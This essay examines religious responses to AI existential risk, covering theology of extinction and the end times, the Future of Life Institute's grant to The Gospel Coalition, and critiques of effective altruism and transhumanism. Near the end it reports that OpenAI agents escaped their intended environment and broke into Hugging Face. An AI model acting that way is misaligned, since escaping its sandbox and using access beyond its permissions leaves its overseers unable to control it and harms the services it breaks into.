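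Other believers reply that trust in God does not excuse people from acting. Dyer writes that while Christians await "God's final work" to redeem creation, they must reshape their tools for the good of their neighbours. Similarly, under the law of the parapet, a builder must put a wall around a roof even though God could catch anyone who fell. Green quotes a papal teaching that the Church must "above all protect mankind from self-destruction", which implies that mankind could destroy itself.

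A believer can also reject the idea that humanity will go extinct and still fear a terrible disaster. In the story of Noah, God saves humanity by saving one family, so a promise that humanity will survive doesn't rule out the deaths of most people. John Wyatt, a research scientist with the AI Christian Partnership, told Ling-Davies that talk of extinction "seems overblown" but that powerful AI agents could cause catastrophic damage to computer systems. Someone with his views could support testing, licensing and perhaps a ban. If safety groups conceded the point about extinction to such people, they would lose the longtermist argument that extinction deserves priority over every other disaster, but little else.

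### AI as a sign of the end

Many American clergy believe in the end times. Christianity Today (2016) reported on a telephone survey of 1,000 Protestant senior pastors. A third expected the rapture, when Jesus takes Christians up into the sky as the end times begin, and about half expected the Antichrist, a false messiah, to appear in the future. The figures are ten years old, and the pastors disagreed about the details.

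Higgins (2026) gives a recent example in *AI Has a God Problem*. Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church in South Carolina, began a sermon with the Book of Revelation and told his congregation of about 150, "AI wants to be God." They had been asking him about AI, and he says it makes them more anxious than anything else has in his roughly fifty years of preaching. He told Higgins that as more people predict doom, others conclude that "the preacher must have been right".

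Hutchinson's congregation takes AI as seriously as safety groups do, but for different reasons. When a computer scientist warns of disaster, members may hear confirmation of the Bible. The natural response is to repent and get ready, since no treaty could change an ending that they believe God has already revealed. In the secular argument, AI might kill people out of indifference, whereas the enemy in Revelation is evil and wants worship. A person who believes that AI serves this enemy might reject the medical tools that FLI supports along with the systems it opposes.

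Jones warns that future AI will lead people astray in ways that look less like the golden calf and more like "the figures of apocalyptic prophecy". He was writing for Seventh-day Adventists, whose church grew out of a movement that expected Christ to return in the 1840s, so he could expect their attention. Yet he ends by recommending licensing, safety standards and liability, which are modest measures for a threat described in apocalyptic terms.

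Christians who want to act have a good reply in the Gospels, where Jesus says that nobody knows the day or the hour. They cannot be sure these are the last days, so they still have to look after the world as if it will continue. Dyer asks for laws and safety testing even though his seminary has long taught that the rapture is coming.

### Is survival the highest good?

Many religions teach that some things are worse than everyone dying, though secular campaigners tend to assume that nothing could be. For people who expect an afterlife, death does not end everything that matters. Christians honour martyrs, who chose death over denying their faith, and Jesus asked what anyone gains by winning the whole world and losing their soul. Chaudhary quotes a verse of the Qur'an in which God says, "it is We who give Life and Death".

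This need not weaken the case for caution. A martyr gives up her own life, while a company that gambles on superintelligence risks the lives of people who never agreed to it. The ordinary religious prohibition on killing is enough to condemn this, no matter where survival ranks among other goods. Green goes further and argues that because God is existence itself, to love God is "to will to stay alive". He calls life on Earth the precondition for loving God.

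Jones seems to accept that some things matter more than survival. He writes that AI "threatens not just lives but ways of life", and his last sentence is "Souls are at stake." Readers who agree with him might oppose an AI system that is safe by secular standards if it drew their children away from the faith.

### FLI's guest essays

Among FLI's essays from six religious perspectives, only the Catholic one, by Green, mentions human extinction. He wants AI to help reduce the risk of extinction. He does not say outright that AI development should slow down, because supporters and opponents of slowing down both believe their approach will protect humanity. But he reads the papal teaching on self-destruction as favouring caution. He traces the value of survival to Thomas Aquinas and thinks reason alone can establish it, so a Catholic could make much the same argument to a secular lawmaker as to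 a bishop.

Religious groups can use the same phrase and mean different things by it. In Kalman's account, Southern Baptists take "the image of God" to mean that biological humans, including embryos, rank above everything else, so no AI could ever be a person. He understands Jewish thought to value humanlike behaviour as well, and he thinks people should consider granting some degree of personhood to machines that present themselves as people. Kalman does not claim to speak for all Jews, but a rabbi who agreed with him would have trouble signing the Vatican appeal, which opposes legal rights for AI.

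His essay also makes a religious argument for taking control seriously. He compares AI developers to God, who also made something in his own image and worried that it would go wrong. He writes that developers call this the alignment problem and Jews call it "all of history". If people kept going wrong even after God gave them the law at Sinai, a company's instructions to its AI are unlikely to be perfect either.

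Chaudhary wants individuals and communities to be able to refuse AI without suffering for it, which is quite different from a ban. This would protect a mosque that did not want chatbots, or a family that did not want AI in its children's school, but an uncontrolled superintelligence could still kill the people who had refused it along with everyone else.

Pandya (2024), in *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities*, worries that humans will lose control gradually. He writes that human beings are "slowly becoming irrelevant" as algorithms take over their decisions and leave them without purpose. This is closer to Jones's picture of people handing over one decision after another than to the sudden catastrophe that many safety researchers fear. In Pandya's account of Hinduism, people need free will to grow spiritually and to bear responsibility for their karma, so a comfortable life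 run by machines would still be a spiritual disaster. He also quotes the founder of his movement, who said that dark times should be a call to action rather than a cause for despair.

The Buddhist essay is the furthest from the secular argument, though it uses the same vocabulary. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025) applies the term "existential risk" to the digital attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention and selling access to it. He argues that people who cannot direct their own attention cannot freely form intentions, and so can no longer tell choice from compulsion. He therefore thinks that solving the alignment problem by making AI do what its designers and users want is not enough, because human wants conflict and AI amplifies them. A perfectly obedient system could make this worse by giving people whatever they crave.

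In the summary of a talk, *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity*, Hershock agrees with FLI that superintelligence poses existential risks, which he calls undeniable. But he proposes to turn them into "evolutionary opportunities", and presenting them that way would make it hard to argue for red lines.

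## Suspicion about who pays

Hershock's essay is on FLI's website, so readers can see who published it. FLI's involvement is harder to notice when it pays for someone else's podcast or conference. On 16 September 2026, the Christian news organization WORLD reported that The Gospel Coalition had confirmed a grant from an "anti-AI nonprofit". The same week, members of the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name, and FLI has taken money from effective altruists.

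### The Gospel Coalition's grant

The Gospel Coalition gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) access to a very large audience. The coalition's website has nearly 30 million users a year, according to its *Ancient Gospel, Future Church* (2025), and its annual conferences draw more than 7,000 people. FLI's grant supports the podcast *Silicon Spiritualities*, events and training. FLI does not state the amount, but the programme's limit was $300,000.

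The word "confirms" in WORLD's headline suggests that somebody had already asked the coalition about the money. FLI names the coalition in its public list of winners, but the list is undated, so it doesn't show whether the grant was public before September.

The podcast's launch page, The Gospel Coalition's *Introducing Silicon Spiritualities*, invites people to donate, join a discussion group and register for a course, but does not mention FLI. The podcast's main page doesn't mention FLI either, nor does the page where The Gospel Coalition asks readers for gifts towards the podcast and its other AI work. The coalition may have acknowledged FLI elsewhere, perhaps in an episode, or written these pages before FLI's grant was final. Even so, someone deciding whether to give would probably want to know that another funder was already paying for part of the work.

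Other religious projects have been more open about their funding. The Institute for Security and Technology named both FLI and the grant programme when it announced its courses for churches and mosques. Christianity Today (2025), another evangelical publisher, explained its funding after a false rumour that it had taken millions of dollars from the US government's foreign aid agency. It called helping readers understand its funding "sound journalistic hygiene".

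WORLD's label for FLI is too broad. FLI opposes systems that nobody can control, but it wants advanced AI to "benefit everyone as tools". The coalition is stricter than its funder about using AI for writing. Sharper Iron's *Our Line in the Sand on AI* (2026) quotes the coalition's August 2026 announcement that it did not want "AI's tentacles" on any of its written work.

A publisher has its own reasons to care whether a devotional writer used a chatbot, and FLI has no obvious interest in the question. A suspicious reader might still see FLI's influence in that rule, since FLI had planned to choose its grantees by May. The coalition said it wanted readers to trust that its work was "human-made", and the same concern for trust is a good reason to tell them who paid for it.

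### The attacks on effective altruism

The administration was responding to calls from prominent people in AI for slower development. On 14 September, President Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Pentagon also posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

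Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. The administration said it worried that safety rules would help China win the AI race. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, adds that it also feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market. She describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

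People outside the movement shared that anxiety. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Hostility to AI seems to her to have grown since the attacks began, but the poll alone cannot show whether the attacks had any effect.

None of the officials quoted by Scribner and Forlini mentioned The Gospel Coalition, and the timing of WORLD's report may have been a coincidence. But the attacks made the grant more embarrassing. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites. Many evangelicals support Trump, and some of them could now see the grant as money from his opponents, though in the spring it would have seemed merely obscure.

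### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had offered a theory about this money ten months earlier, in November 2025, when he was Trump's adviser on AI. He wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had created public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his claim that billionaires in the effective altruism movement had paid for a $1 billion propaganda campaign.

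Sacks drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a few donors: Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was convicted of fraud. She puts their combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion. She says Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was by far the largest funder. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

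Her research supports Sacks's claim about how concentrated the money is, but it does not show that the money bought propaganda. Her total includes efforts to study the risk as well as to reduce it, and Open Philanthropy has funded technical safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign to turn the public against AI companies. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of AI and realize its benefits.

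As evidence that the donors had changed public opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in their news media, politics and job markets, among other things, so the gap is very weak evidence that a few American donors changed opinion.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues supports this, since warnings about existential risk came last. The 63% in the Politico poll is some evidence against it, but someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still care more about keeping a job. A $1 billion propaganda campaign about extinction that left people with those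 priorities would have largely failed.

Adelstein also says Weiss-Blatt's map shows separate organizations using similar language, which doesn't prove that they coordinate. But "top down" is a fair description of the outreach to churches. FLI started the outreach because it wanted religious communities involved in the debate, and it offered to pay for organizers, though many of the people they reach may already have had worries of their own.

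### Where FLI's money comes from

The Future of Life Institute's early money came from Elon Musk, who paid for its first programme of academic grants soon after its founding in 2014. According to the institute's *Finances*, it has since received more than 1,800 donations and does not accept any from Big Tech.

One gift is much larger than the others that have a published amount. In 2021 Buterin gave FLI a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that he had received without asking. He expected FLI to raise $10 million to $25 million by selling it, according to Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, but FLI raised about $500 million. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values the gift at $665.8 million. The price of such tokens can change greatly within days, so the higher figure may be their value on the day he gave them.

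Buterin, FLI's largest known donor, has since become uneasy about how the organization uses its money. Malwa reports that he supported FLI for its broad plan to reduce existential risks but now fears that its turn to political campaigning could have "authoritarian" results, a concern that conservative critics of FLI could quote.

His complaint is also good evidence that he does not control FLI. The gift was unconditional and part of it serves as an endowment, so FLI's leaders decide how to use it. A pastor who wants to know what FLI hopes to get from a grant would learn more from its published positions than from its donor list. The endowment protects FLI from donor pressure, but it also lets FLI continue a campaign that its donors dislike.

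FLI's direct funding from effective altruist organizations looks small next to what it raised from Buterin's tokens. The EA Forum, a website for the movement, lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which together are less than 0.5% of the token proceeds. InfluenceWatch also lists Founders Pledge, which it describes as an effective altruist group, among FLI's funders.

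FLI's ties to effective altruism are well documented, including through Tallinn, who co-founded FLI and is one of the donors Weiss-Blatt names. It is much less clear that effective altruists paid for The Gospel Coalition's podcast. That depends mainly on whether Buterin counts as one. Weiss-Blatt includes him in that circle, but Buterin's complaint about FLI suggests that people in the circle agree on little beyond the danger of AI.

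Public records may not be enough to trace a particular grant back to a donor. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) told applicants for its religious grants that it might pay them directly, through donor-advised funds (accounts held by another charity), or through other partners. Tax filings also appear late. When the Washington Examiner looked for an FLI donation to a journalism charity, FLI's latest filing went only to the end of 2023. FLI's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 are already available in the German parliament's lobby register, but audited accounts usually report totals rather than donors' names.

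### How a grant can set a ministry's agenda

Critics of the grant can argue that FLI's money influences what The Gospel Coalition spends time on, without having to show that FLI told it what to believe. A conference has a limited number of sessions, and a ministry has limited staff. If a funder pays for sessions on AI, those sessions may take time from ones on marriage, prayer or poverty. People can go home thinking about the funder's subject even when the speakers are sincere and the doctrine hasn't changed.

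The funder also chooses whom to support. Ministries that already worry about AI can hire staff and make more episodes, while those that consider it a distraction get nothing from the programme. After several years, a denomination could come to regard AI as urgent partly because the people who thought so had more money to spread their view. FLI's discretion over later payments may strengthen this effect, since a grantee that loses interest in AI could lose those payments.

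Conservative reporters have made a similar case about secular journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg and TIME. Its funders include FLI and Open Philanthropy. The Examiner found that AI safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent topics, though it did not compare them with other reporters who cover AI. Its strongest example was NBC News, which took on a Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. Even if that is true, outside funding can give a newsroom that is cutting staff more AI coverage than it would have paid for itself.

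Evangelicals had already argued about secular funding for church courses. In 2023 a secular foundation gave $500,000 to a Christian organization for *The After Party*, a small-group curriculum on politics, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Redeeming Babel* (2023). The anti-abortion group Live Action objected that the foundation was also a major Planned Parenthood donor. It quoted the writer Megan Basham, who doubted that secular progressive funders would develop such a curriculum "without an eye toward affecting policy".

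FLI openly says it wants religious leaders to draw red lines, and it lists policy work among the things it may fund. Stating these aims is more honest than pretending to have none, but it also gives churchgoers a stronger reason to want to know when FLI has paid for what they are hearing.

If listeners don't know that FLI, which campaigns against superintelligence, helped pay for a podcast, they may take the host's worry as independent evidence that evangelicals share FLI's fears. Disclosure lets them take the funding into account. NBC handled this well when its Tarbell fellow reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including FLI. NBC told readers that FLI partly funded the organization paying the reporter.

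### Replies to the critics

FLI can fairly say that it did not hide the grant, since its public list names the coalition and describes the work. On 17 July 2026, two months before WORLD's report, it had also published the amounts of two related grants, to the Faith Matters Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies. Those disclosures make the missing amounts for the sixteen projects harder to explain. Privacy might explain some of the omissions, since a small Muslim or Christian group could face trouble at home for taking American money, but that reason hardly applies to a large American website.

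The list is useful to journalists, but a podcast listener is unlikely to look for it. The Gospel Coalition can more easily inform its own audience, and probably has the main responsibility to do so. FLI could help by requiring grantees to acknowledge its support. Its published terms for the religious programme do not include this requirement.

Another defence is that grantees choose their own red lines, and the coalition's output gives little sign that funders dictate it. In The Gospel Coalition's podcast episode *How should churches use AI*, the guests discuss sermon preparation and warn against using AI as a substitute for relationships. The host wants Christians to embrace helpful technologies while protecting the human parts of church life. Little in the episode would be useful to someone campaigning about the risk of extinction.

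FLI does not list the coalition's six-week online course among the things it funds, though the course sounds closer to FLI's concerns. The sign-up page, The Gospel Coalition's *Get Ready for the Age of AI* (2026), includes the question "Are you ready for the AI apocalypse?" But the subjects it mentions are education, work, companionship, death and art. "Apocalypse" is probably a play on the word's original meaning, a revelation, since the page describes AI as "revealing and remaking our world".

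This is evidence against the charge that FLI dictates content, but not against the charge that it helps set the agenda, because all of this material is about AI. Still, FLI's money probably did not create The Gospel Coalition's interest in AI. The coalition also asks readers to support the podcast, and it has a project called the AI Christian Benchmark, which does not appear in FLI's description of the grant. FLI's money may have paid for more episodes or freed the coalition's own money for other work.

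Evangelical interest in AI also predates FLI's religious programme. The 2019 statement of principles came five years before FLI published its first religious essay. Its signers included J.D. Greear, president of the Southern Baptist Convention, and Jim Daly, president of Focus on the Family, according to Prude's *Evangelical leaders speak out on AI*, a report for WORLD itself. Jason Thacker, who worked for the convention's policy arm, told Christianity Today that Christians needed "a common starting point" for decisions about how the technology would develop.

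The 2019 signers, however, were calm about the future. The evangelical letters and statements against uncontrollable AI date from 2025, when FLI was already working with clergy. The earlier record therefore shows that evangelical concern about AI did not originate with FLI, but not how far FLI has directed that concern towards superintelligence.

Besides FLI, outside funders include the John Templeton Foundation, which is paying for the courses at Notre Dame and gave the University of Oxford £1.6 million for a theological research project on AI. Anyone who objects in principle to outside money shaping religious thought about AI has reason to ask about Templeton's priorities too.

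The last defence is that the AI industry spends far more than its critics. This is true of total spending, but most of the industry's money goes on chips, buildings and staff rather than persuasion. Political spending is a fairer comparison, and there the gap is less obvious. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. That is at least 65 times the maximum for FLI's religious grants, but about a fifth of what FLI raised from Buterin's tokens. FLI has spread its money over many years and many kinds of work, so neither comparison shows which side spends more on persuasion.

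Industry spending gives critics a reason to apply the same standard to both sides. Sacks has an interest of his own as a venture capitalist, and a church that accepted money or free software from an AI company should explain that to its members, just as it should explain a grant from FLI.

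## Suspicion of the safety movement's beliefs and culture

Some listeners would have objected to The Gospel Coalition's podcast even if every page about it had named FLI as a funder, because they disagree with what people in the AI safety movement believe. They think effective altruists have a cold idea of love, and they suspect that people who fear AI share the AI companies' hope of outgrowing the human body. They also say the movement is itself a religion, with its own prophets and apocalypse. Critics often combine these complaints, but a pastor could accept any one of them and reject the others.

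### Effective altruism and special duties

The philosopher Peter Singer made effective altruism's founding argument in 1972. He argued that people must prevent suffering when they can do so with little sacrifice, and that it makes no moral difference whether the sufferer is a neighbour's child or a stranger on another continent. Effective altruists therefore compare charities by how much good each does per dollar, wherever the recipients live. Longtermists extend the same concern to people who do not exist yet.

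Religions also require care for strangers, but most add duties that depend on relationships. A parent owes her own child more than she owes other children, and members of a congregation owe one another visits, meals and prayers that they do not owe everyone.

Maaike Harmsen, a Reformed theologian and preacher in the Netherlands, uses the Gospels to criticize effective altruism in Christianity Today's *What Silicon Valley’s New Ethical Thinking Gets Right—and Wrong* (2024). She writes that by effective altruism's standard, it makes no sense to leave ninety-nine people to save one, or to "waste" expensive perfume on the feet of Jesus. She asks whether the Good Samaritan stopped to consider if helping the man by the road was the best use of his time and money.

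The story of the perfume is the hardest of these for an effective altruist. Onlookers in the Gospel object that the perfume could have been sold and the money given to the poor, as an effective altruist would, and Jesus defends the woman. The Samaritan is a weaker example because he helped a man from a hostile people, to whom he owed nothing by the standards of his day, so Singer could also cite him in support.

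William Thibeau, of the conservative Claremont Institute, makes a secular version of the complaint in Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*. He borrows from Alasdair MacIntyre, a philosopher many Catholics admire. MacIntyre described the bureaucrat as the typical figure of the twentieth century, a person who claims authority on the grounds that he is effective and treats values as a private matter. Thibeau thinks effective altruists convert every good into units such as lives saved, then dismiss as backward anyone who refuses to do so. He also accuses them of regarding a father's preference for his own daughter as an "evolutionary defect".

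That last charge is unfair to many of them. As Harmsen notes, William MacAskill, the movement's best-known thinker, promotes giving away 10% of income, the same share as a traditional tithe. Donors keep the rest for their families and everything else. Strict impartiality would require giving far more, so in practice effective altruists leave room for special duties that Singer's argument does not obviously allow.

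The complaint also has less force against the warning about AI than against effective altruism in general. A mother who cares only about her daughter has a strong reason to oppose a machine that might kill the child. Impartiality matters when people rank causes, because someone who gives equal weight to future people may put preventing extinction far above the local food bank. A congregation can reject that ranking, keep its food bank open and still ask its senator to restrict dangerous AI.

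Harmsen's worry about ends and means is more troubling for anyone deciding whether to trust a safety group. She thinks focusing too narrowly on distant goals can lead people to use unethical methods. Someone who believes he is preventing the end of the world could certainly excuse much dishonesty. Bankman-Fried gave effective altruism and longtermism as reasons for founding FTX, and Harmsen cites a Time report that leaders of the movement ignored repeated warnings about him.

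She also objects that technologists look for technical solutions where only a change of heart would help. Her example is an open letter that called for a pause in AI development but never mentioned the algorithms already keeping people addicted to their screens. This objection applies less well to FLI's religious programme, since its call for proposals covers children, work and community life.

Effective altruists and religious believers still differ in vocabulary. The Atlantic's *Why Christian Intellectuals Are So Unsettled by AI* objects to companies that market digital girlfriends to lonely young people, and says Christians express this unease best because they are comfortable with words like "sin". An effective altruist could count the harm if the product made its users miserable. If it left them content, an effective altruist might conclude that it did more good than harm, but many believers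 would still say that something was wrong.

### Believers inside the movement

Some Christians call themselves effective altruists and have their own organization, Effective Altruism for Christians. One of them answered the criticism in Juicy Ecumenism's *Christianity Versus Effective Altruism* (2023) by describing effective altruism as a tool for loving people better, especially the poor and sick far away. This Christian argued that good stewardship requires research because the best places to give do 10 to 100 times as much good as the average.

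The same reply affirms the duties that critics say effective altruists neglect, including care for church and family. It also affirms a duty to trust God to preserve the future of the earth, which removes much of the longtermist's reason for urgency. A Christian who believes this might give generously to fight malaria but see little need to fund work to prevent extinction.

Leah Libresco Sargeant, a Catholic writer, is closer to the world of AI safety. She once worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, an organization that grew out of the rationalist community. On a podcast from the Christian magazine Plough (2023), she spoke about effective altruism as someone who considers herself part of it. Her example shows that a believer can take part in this culture without giving up her faith, but it doesn't show how many others would be comfortable doing so.

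Another Christian writer, in Plough's *Your Shoes Belong to Someone Else*, questions the movement's utilitarian criteria and its turn towards existential risk. The writer argues that nobody can love a billion children the way they can love a child drowning in front of them. Yet reading Singer left the writer "convicted and, frankly, ashamed" of a household with three cars and a Disney Plus subscription. The writer accepts that special duties are real but thinks they are also a convenient excuse for keeping the money.

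The New Atlantis essay *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* separates "Normie EA", the sensible advice about helping others, from the parts of effective altruism that seem strange. Many Christians would probably make a similar distinction, seeing malaria nets as sensible and concern about superintelligence as strange. That is awkward for AI safety organizations, because their whole purpose is the part that seems strange.

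### Transhumanist hopes

The complaint about transhumanism is more about what people want AI to do for them if it goes well. Russell Moore, an evangelical columnist at Christianity Today (not the Johnnie Moore who wrote to President Trump), has long disliked what technologists hope for. Moore (2025), in *Moore to the Point*, criticizes a mechanistic view of the human person. He recalls that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has spoken of uploading his consciousness to a computer to live forever, was asked whether God exists and replied, "Not yet." This reminds Moore of Genesis 3, where the serpent promises Eve that she will not die and will be like God.

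The journal article *Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* argues on philosophical grounds against extreme transhumanism, which means prolonging a person's mental life without the body's organic parts. It maintains that human beings are animals and that an animal cannot become inorganic, so the process would eliminate the person it was supposed to enhance. If a person is instead distinct from the animal, the person might survive, but the process would still kill the animal.

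Anyone who accepts this argument has reason to fear both that a hostile or indifferent AI system could kill everyone and that everyone could volunteer for an upgrade that nobody survives. To them, some versions of a safe and successful superintelligence would be almost as bad as a failure.

Kurzweil, however, is not a campaigner against AI. Critics usually link transhumanism to the safety movement by pointing to a shared history. Émile Torres, a former longtermist philosopher, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the label "TESCREAL" for a set of beliefs that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Religious writers have repeated some of this criticism. Harmsen quotes Torres's view that effective altruism and longtermism are "toxic ideologies".

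Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* disputes how useful the label is, but grants that it draws attention to the philosophy behind many conversations in Silicon Valley. The label does reflect a shared intellectual history. In 2000, when he wanted to hasten superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the organization that became MIRI. He concluded only later that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. But the label is a poor guide to what someone would do about AI, because it covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, while the investor Marc Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation.

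FLI mainly replies that it shares the complaint, as Jones's essay and FLI's call for religious projects show. This should reassure a pastor who worries that a grant comes with transhumanist teaching. But FLI's criticism of a secular elite is slightly odd, since several of its best-known donors made their fortunes in technology and could easily belong to that elite.

Not all believers reject transhumanism either. According to Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?*, the Christian Transhumanist Association arose among evangelical Protestants in 2014. Its members say technology, combined with following Christ, can make people "more human", and they avoid the word "posthuman". Catholic scholars have been more wary. Juicy Ecumenism's *How Should Christians Respond to Transhumanism?* (2025) describes a panel where a philosopher, a systems theorist and a Catholic bioethicist, Father Michael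 Baggot, examined transhumanism as a challenge to Christianity.

A church considering a partnership could ask a safety group what it hopes a safe superintelligence would be used for. Some staff would mention curing diseases, which few churches oppose. Others might mention ending death, and the church would then know where the partnership was likely to fail.

### How far the comparison with religion holds

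In *Building God, Fearing Doom*, Woodward (2026) introduces a Religion News Service podcast by claiming that "a theology of sorts" has been building in Silicon Valley. Some people there expect AI to overcome death, and others expect it to end civilization. Secular critics have been harsher. Stock (2026) makes the accusation of a cult in her title, *The cult of AI armageddon*. Thibeau points to the Zizians, whom he describes as a cult that splintered from the Bay Area rationalist scene, and links them to six killings.

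In its strongest form, the comparison describes a small community that has its own vocabulary and believes a being of godlike intelligence is coming. Its leaders foretell that this being will either end disease and death or kill everyone. Few outsiders understand the danger, so members have a duty to warn them before it is too late.

Much of the evidence usually cited for religious belief about AI comes from people who want to build a godlike AI. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has compared starting a technology company to starting a religion, and that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt calls AI "the arrival of an alien intelligence". Perrigo cites OpenAI's former chief scientist and the slogan "feel the AGI". The most obvious creed belongs to Andreessen, who opposes the safety movement. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning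 the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that he writes "We believe in evolution" twice in his manifesto.

Some religious criticism also targets the industry. In *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises*, published in The Christian Century, Colton Bernasol recalls a seminary lecture on the promise of AI where a chatbot began picking up its own voice from the room's speakers and broke down. An audience member defended the technology, saying it would let everybody be a manager. Bernasol heard a fusion of religion, technology and capitalism that sacrifices workers. His criticisms are compatible with supporting a ban on superintelligence.

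The comparison fits the safety movement itself unevenly:

| Feature of a religion | Closest match in the safety movement | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | Forecasts of human extinction | Partly, though many forecasters give odds and revise them |
| A coming god | Superintelligence | Partly, though campaigners want to prevent its arrival |
| Salvation | Hopes that safe AI will end disease and death | Well for transhumanists, badly for those who just want a ban |
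| A community set apart | Rationalist circles around San Francisco | Well there, much less well for engineers and clergy who sign letters |
| Worship | None | Badly |
| An agreed creed | A shared fear of losing control | Badly on dates, odds and remedies |

It would be very unusual for members of a religion to lobby governments to stop their god from coming. Belief in the Antichrist is closer to the safety movement's view of AI, because Christians expect him but do not worship him. However, few Christians think that governments could prevent his arrival.

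Defenders most often point to disagreement among insiders. Front Porch Republic's *Seeds, Scribes, and Jeremiahs* (2026) quotes a review of *The Scaling Era*, a book of interviews with AI insiders. Some of them expect AGI within five years and others within decades, and they disagree about whether current safety methods are good enough. The reviewer argues that mere hype would have produced more uniformity. This is a fair reply to the charge of hype but a weaker one to the comparison with religion, because Christians have also disagreed for two thousand years about when the end times will come.

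The Zizians are no more representative of the movement than a violent sect would be of Christianity. Thibeau mentions them alongside Yudkowsky's statement that nations should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Readers may find this reckless, but Yudkowsky was writing about how governments might enforce an international agreement, not asking private citizens to attack anyone.

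Some believers take the idea of a summoned god more literally than rationalists, most of whom think superintelligence would be dangerous software. Christianity Today advertised Moore's interview with the writer Paul Kingsnorth by asking whether people have been "summoning something we cannot control" and why AI feels more like a presence than a tool. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, told Blaze Media, "We are summoning the demon".

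The accusation of worshipping AI can also apply to churches. Mere Orthodoxy's *American Evangelicals Long for the Embrace of the Machine God* argues that evangelicals crave certainty and seldom ask how the tools they adopt will shape them. By that argument, a church that lets a chatbot answer its hardest questions is closer to worshipping AI than anyone who campaigns to restrict it.

### Whether the messenger matters

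The forecast could match a religious belief perfectly and still be true. Horton (2026), in *AI and Silicon Valley’s “Spirituality Without Religion”*, begins with the murderous computer in the film *2001* and observes that Hollywood has made a lot of money from extinction by robots, but resembling a film doesn't make the forecast false either. Christians are also in a weak position to argue that a belief must be wrong because it resembles a religion.

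The resemblance does give outsiders a reason to put less weight on the number of believers. If people in a close community believe something partly in order to belong, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments. The sensible response is to look for evidence that does not depend on the community's judgment.

Some evidence of danger now exists that does not depend on the safety movement's beliefs or culture. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. The break-in is good evidence that companies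 can lose control of AI systems for a time, but much weaker evidence that such a loss would kill everyone.

Insiders' testimony is harder to weigh. Deseret News (2026) published a sympathetic opinion piece about an open letter in which 1,376 engineers and other experts asked for slower development until people could be sure of controlling AI. At least a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that they expected repercussions. Evangelicals Now reports that a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. These people know the technology well, but some belong to the same social world as the safety movement, so their agreement with it is not fully independent.

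Russell Moore, who criticized technology leaders in *Tech Broligarchs Want Jesus Out of the Way* (Moore, 2025), has since argued for listening to them anyway. He published *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026) on 16 September 2026, the same day as WORLD's report on The Gospel Coalition's grant. In the column, he notes that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, and asks why nobody cares.

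Moore's point about company leaders applies at least as well to rationalists and effective altruists. Disliking them doesn't change what an AI system can do. An executive who calls his own product nearly uncontrollable also seems to be speaking against his interests, and courts and historians tend to give such admissions extra weight.

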